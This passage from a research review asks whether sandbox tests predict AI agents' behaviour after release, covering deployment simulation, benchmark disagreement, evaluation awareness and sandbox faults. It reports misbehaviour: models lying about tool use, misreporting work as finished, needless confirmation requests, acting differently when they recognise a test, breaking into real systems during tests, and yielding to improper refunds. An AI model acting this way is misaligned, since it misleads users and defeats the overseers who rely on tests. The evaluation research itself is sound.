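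Better reporting alone would still not produce a harm rate. Kumar and colleagues cite NASA's warning that its own reports cannot show how often events happen or whether they are becoming more common. Reports can give a usable rate when nearly all events are reported. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the FAA's reporting systems, so the number of reported collisions can be divided by the number of flights. For agents, companies would have to report how many runs they had and how many of those encountered the hazard, as well as the runs that went wrong.

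## Do sandbox scores predict behaviour after release?

Few developers have published forecasts of a model's behaviour and then compared them with what happened after release. The largest comparison so far covers ChatGPT conversations. Its forecasts were often close, but overall they were no more accurate than assuming nothing would change. There is much less evidence for agents that use tools.

### What a fair test of a forecast needs

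Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score forecasts the outcome it stands for. To measure it, researchers need a forecast fixed before anyone sees the outcome, an outcome measured after release, and a baseline forecast for comparison. Fixing the forecast prevents researchers from adjusting the test until it matches the outcome. Without a baseline, an easy prediction can look impressive. For example, if an agent has deleted the wrong records in 1% of jobs every month for a year, anyone can forecast 1% for next month without running a test. ROGUE-AI rebuilt known incidents and was not designed to test forecasts.

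Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, define the error of a simulated test as a difference:

gap = score in simulation − score in the real environment

A sandbox test can be useful for choosing between agents even if its scores differ greatly from scores on the same metric after release. If the test overstates every agent's harm rate tenfold, for example, it still ranks them correctly. The ranking can go wrong when the gap differs between agents, as in some results on tool calls that Liu and colleagues cite. With requests in English, GPT-5 made errors in 13.5% of cases and Qwen3-Next-80B in 5.5%. With the same requests in Chinese, the rates were 28.5% and 46.5%. A test in English would therefore have favoured Qwen3-Next-80B, even for Chinese speakers, for whom it made more errors than GPT-5.

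### Replaying real conversations with a new model

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) announced a method called deployment simulation. The full account came in July from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The method has four steps:

1. Sample recent ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
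2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have a language model with fixed instructions check each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or false statements about tools. The share it flags is the forecast.
4. After release, apply the same instructions to the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered 20 new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The other 40 forecasts, for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, were retrospective.

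The table shows five of the 20 rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
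| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, the simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which is the sort of warning a developer would want. The worst failure is in the last row, where the simulation predicted a large fall in calculator hacking, but the rate rose to 21 times the forecast.

### Did the forecasts beat the baselines?

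Across all 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts, and using the previous model's rates as the forecast would have given about 0.87.

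Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a baseline that assumed rates wouldn't change after release. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better than the baseline's (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where they had changed less. Developers can't tell before release which categories will change that much, but the baseline can never predict that a problem will get worse.

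The other baseline was a set of hard prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already used these prompts in launch decisions, but they cover only nine categories, all disallowed content. Across three releases, rates in those categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%).

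The hard prompts were a weak baseline. Always guessing that the rate would rise would have been right in 8 of the 13 cases, one more than the hard prompts. Three of their six misses concerned extremist content. No model had failed the hard prompts on that topic, so the results couldn't predict whether the rate would rise or fall, although the change was plain in hundreds of thousands of real conversations.

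The forecasts registered before the release did not clearly beat either baseline. The improved forecasts from April at first beat the hard-prompt estimates convincingly (p = 0.006), but Williams and colleagues then found an error that had weakened those estimates. Correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047. They say the corrected result should not count as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

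### Why some forecasts missed

To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but the replay often didn't. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Changes in what users asked for mattered less, although all the releases came within about seven months of each other. A new product that people use differently would be a harder test.

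The rates also change after release, so there is no single rate to forecast. For the typical category, they varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the models' instructions.

The outcomes in this study are labels that a language model assigned to single replies, not incidents. The same grader produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, so if it fails to detect some kind of lie, that lie is missing from both and the forecast still looks accurate. The comparison tests whether replayed conversations resemble real ones, but not whether the grader is right or whether anyone suffered harm. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

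### Agents with simulated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder because its next step depends on what its tools return. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent.

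They gave this simulator four aids: the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. A separate model then saw a real ending and a simulated ending of the same session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four, about the rate expected from guessing.

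The researchers replayed GPT-5.4's real sessions with the same model and found similar rates of misbehaviour. They also used the sessions to forecast that GPT-5.5 would be worse in most categories. Neither the paper nor the announcement compares those forecasts with GPT-5.5's behaviour after release. The agent results therefore show that the simulation is realistic for a model already in use, but they do not yet test whether it can predict a model's behaviour before release.

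Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, so in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead. The forecasts were informative for ordinary chat, but much worse for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely related to agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors for these six about 37 times those for the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across all kinds of misalignment, so the finding that forecasts were worse for these six is more reliable than the reported size of the gap. Old chats contain few long tasks with tools, and a sandbox whose tasks are unlike real jobs would have the same weakness.

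### Do safety benchmarks rank models the same way?

Model safety rankings seem to depend heavily on the benchmark, so a developer without deployment data probably can't rely on the best score from one benchmark to choose a model. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four benchmarks and measured how well the rankings agreed on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.10, below the average of 0.25 expected from four random rankings.

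*Safety, or Just Capability?*, the July 2026 audit that also examined how R-Judge scores its judges, repeated the exercise with more models. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on three benchmarks: R-Judge with its stored records, the prompt-injection tests of InjecAgent, and AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. (Only five models completed a fourth benchmark, AgentDojo, which is too few to compare rankings.)

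Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm and nearly the worst on InjecAgent. On R-Judge, it recognized only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. GPT-4.1-nano came first on InjecAgent and 13th on AgentHarm. The rankings may differ partly because AgentHarm, like SABench, gives a good safety score to an agent that does little, even if the model is too weak to finish the harmful task.

Wang and colleagues point out that the benchmarks measure different things, so disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid. Calling a model "the safest" is therefore meaningful only if the harm is specified. A firm worried about deleted customer records would learn little from these three scores, since none measures accidental damage while an agent carries out a harmless request.

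Small samples can also suggest patterns that aren't there. Across 18 models, the rank correlation between how well a model cleared harmless records on R-Judge and how safe it was on AgentHarm was +0.02. Among the first seven models, it was −0.64, which looks like a trade-off between being too suspicious and being too obliging. About a quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

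AgentHarm scores correlated with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards (0.72 after adjusting for general knowledge). Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so some agreement was likely. Comparisons like this relate one test to another and don't involve harm in real use.

Two tests can also agree closely without either predicting serious harm. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models after using a language model to check their replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for staging artificial high-stakes conversations. The two rankings were nearly identical (correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up or agreeing too readily. If so, the agreement provides little evidence about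 rare, severe failures.

### When a simulator passes and the real device fails

A more direct check is to repeat the same actions in the real environment. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, did this with smart lights, which can fail without hurting anyone. They sent fixed sequences of commands to a simulated home and to a real one, where a camera watched the lights. They then calculated

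false clearance risk = P(failure in reality | pass in simulation)

The simulator passed all 240 trials. In 42 of them (17.5%), the camera showed that the real light had not yet responded at the time of the check, a fraction of a second after the command. In 20 trials, the home's software also reported the wrong state at that moment. There were no failures once the lights had settled.

The simulator therefore predicted the lights' final state correctly but was often wrong about their state just after the command. A brief delay is trivial for a lamp, but it would matter for an agent that switches off a heater, checks it at once and moves on, or one that reads a database before an earlier deletion has taken effect. A single "success" score does not distinguish accuracy about the final state from accuracy just after a command.

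Adding a second simulator didn't help. It gave the same verdict as the first on every trial that both could assess, so the two had the same blind spots. Testers who run an agent in several sandboxes built on similar assumptions should expect the same result.

Zhan and colleagues also tried to predict such failures. They estimated the risks from measured trials, fixed those estimates, and tested them on a new arrangement in which a door sensor controlled a lamp. This time the home's own software, with virtual devices, produced the verdicts to be checked. The estimates beat a cruder forecast in all 11 sessions. But in the second round of testing, a simple table of each device's past delays did better in seven of eight sessions. A simple baseline was also hard to beat with ChatGPT. They tested the predictions in a single home and found no failures of reported or final state at two other sites,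 so the rates don't apply to smart homes in general.

### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model behaves differently as a result, its score won't describe its behaviour in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, measures evaluation awareness by how often a model mentions unprompted that it may be in a test, and by how well it can tell tests from real use when asked.

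Williams and colleagues made similar measurements with GPT-5.2. Asked to judge from the record of a run whether it came from a test, the model classified 98.9% to 100% of runs from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The signs of a test were often superficial, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The model's reasoning explicitly mentioned an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs from such tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

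Even a model that identifies every sandbox correctly when asked might behave no differently there. But in the alignment tests, a monitor that read the model's reasoning judged that awareness of the test affected the model's decisions more often than in the simulated conversations. According to the AI Security Institute's case study, some awareness may be unavoidable, because developers want to test models on high-stakes jobs that they would not yet give them in real life, and the job itself is then a clue that the model is being tested.

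Sandbox scores can understate or overstate the harm a model would do after release. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, or it may take risks because it believes nothing is real. Anthropic reports that Claude models broke into real organizations' systems in 2026 during cybersecurity tests whose instructions had described a simulation without internet access. The company's audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and later experiments suggested that believing they are in a simulation makes models more likely to take harmful actions.

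### Faults in the sandbox

A score can also mislead because the sandbox is broken. For *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) built a simulated asset manager in Hong Kong whose agent emails clients from a database of 415 contacts. In trial runs, the sandbox returned wrong results in four ways without any error message:

- A query in an unfamiliar format returned no contacts, as if nobody matched.
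- A misspelt field name was ignored, so the agent got the whole database when it thought it had filtered it.
- Every client's portfolio had the same plausible figures, so the agent had no way to notice its own mistakes.
- Broad searches returned the 50 contacts who were safest to email, so the agent couldn't reach the wrong people however careless it was.

The last fault would have made any agent look safe. Voroshilov found it by asking how the sandbox might be protecting the agent, since no failing test had revealed it. Voroshilov threw out 51 runs because of this and the other faults. The analysis code also had errors, including one that displayed zero for a breach found in 17 of 20 runs.

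Faults in a benchmark can also make agents look worse. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench and found errors or ambiguities in 25, such as a reference answer that broke the airline's own policy. When they removed those tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some rise was inevitable because they began their search for errors with tasks that nearly every agent failed, but they also checked each suspect task by hand.

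Correcting the tasks did not make the success score a good guide to safety. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar success scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

### Do near misses predict later incidents?

No published study appears to have compared agents' near-miss counts with their later incidents, although a small or recent one could have escaped notice. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) urges organizations to collect near misses and use them to update their tests, because industries with good safety records do so. That is a sensible reason to collect them, but it doesn't show that an agent with twice as many near misses will cause more harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that researchers in aviation,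 shipping and cybersecurity already forecast incidents from past records, so the statistical methods exist.

Voroshilov's experiment gives one reason for caution, although both the warning sign and the harm occurred in the sandbox. The agent was supposed to email only existing clients who were professional investors and had agreed to marketing. A simulated manager kept pressing it to reach more people. In one version, the agent's standing instructions stated all three conditions for emailing someone, and in the other they said only that the agent helped with client communications.

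| Instructions | Runs with an over-wide search | Runs that emailed the wrong people |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions stated | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Conditions not stated | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

(The paper's abstract gives two breaches, not four, for the first row.) Over-wide searches came before the harm and were easy to count, but they were equally common in both versions, so counting them would not have identified the more dangerous version. A finer measure, such as whether the agent had checked each recipient's consent before sending, might have done so. The results come from one simulated firm and mainly one model. Voroshilov, who scored the runs alone, has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance.

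The table also shows how a sound test can fail to predict an agent's behaviour at a customer's firm. Testers usually describe a task precisely, while a busy employee may describe it in half a sentence. Here the model, data and pressure were the same, and the instructions alone made the difference between 4 breaches and 13.

A proper test of whether near misses predict incidents would follow the design of OpenAI's study. Before releasing each of several versions of an agent, a company would record its near-miss rate and commit to a forecast of its incident rate. After release, the company would count incidents per encounter with the hazard. The forecasts would have to be more accurate than assuming that each version has the same incident rate as the one before it. If serious harm occurs in about one session in 1,900, as in the coding logs described earlier, the company would need about 45,000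 sessions with each of two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting that one is twice as dangerous as the other. That is too many for most outside researchers, but far fewer than the 1.3 million conversations that Williams and colleagues analysed.
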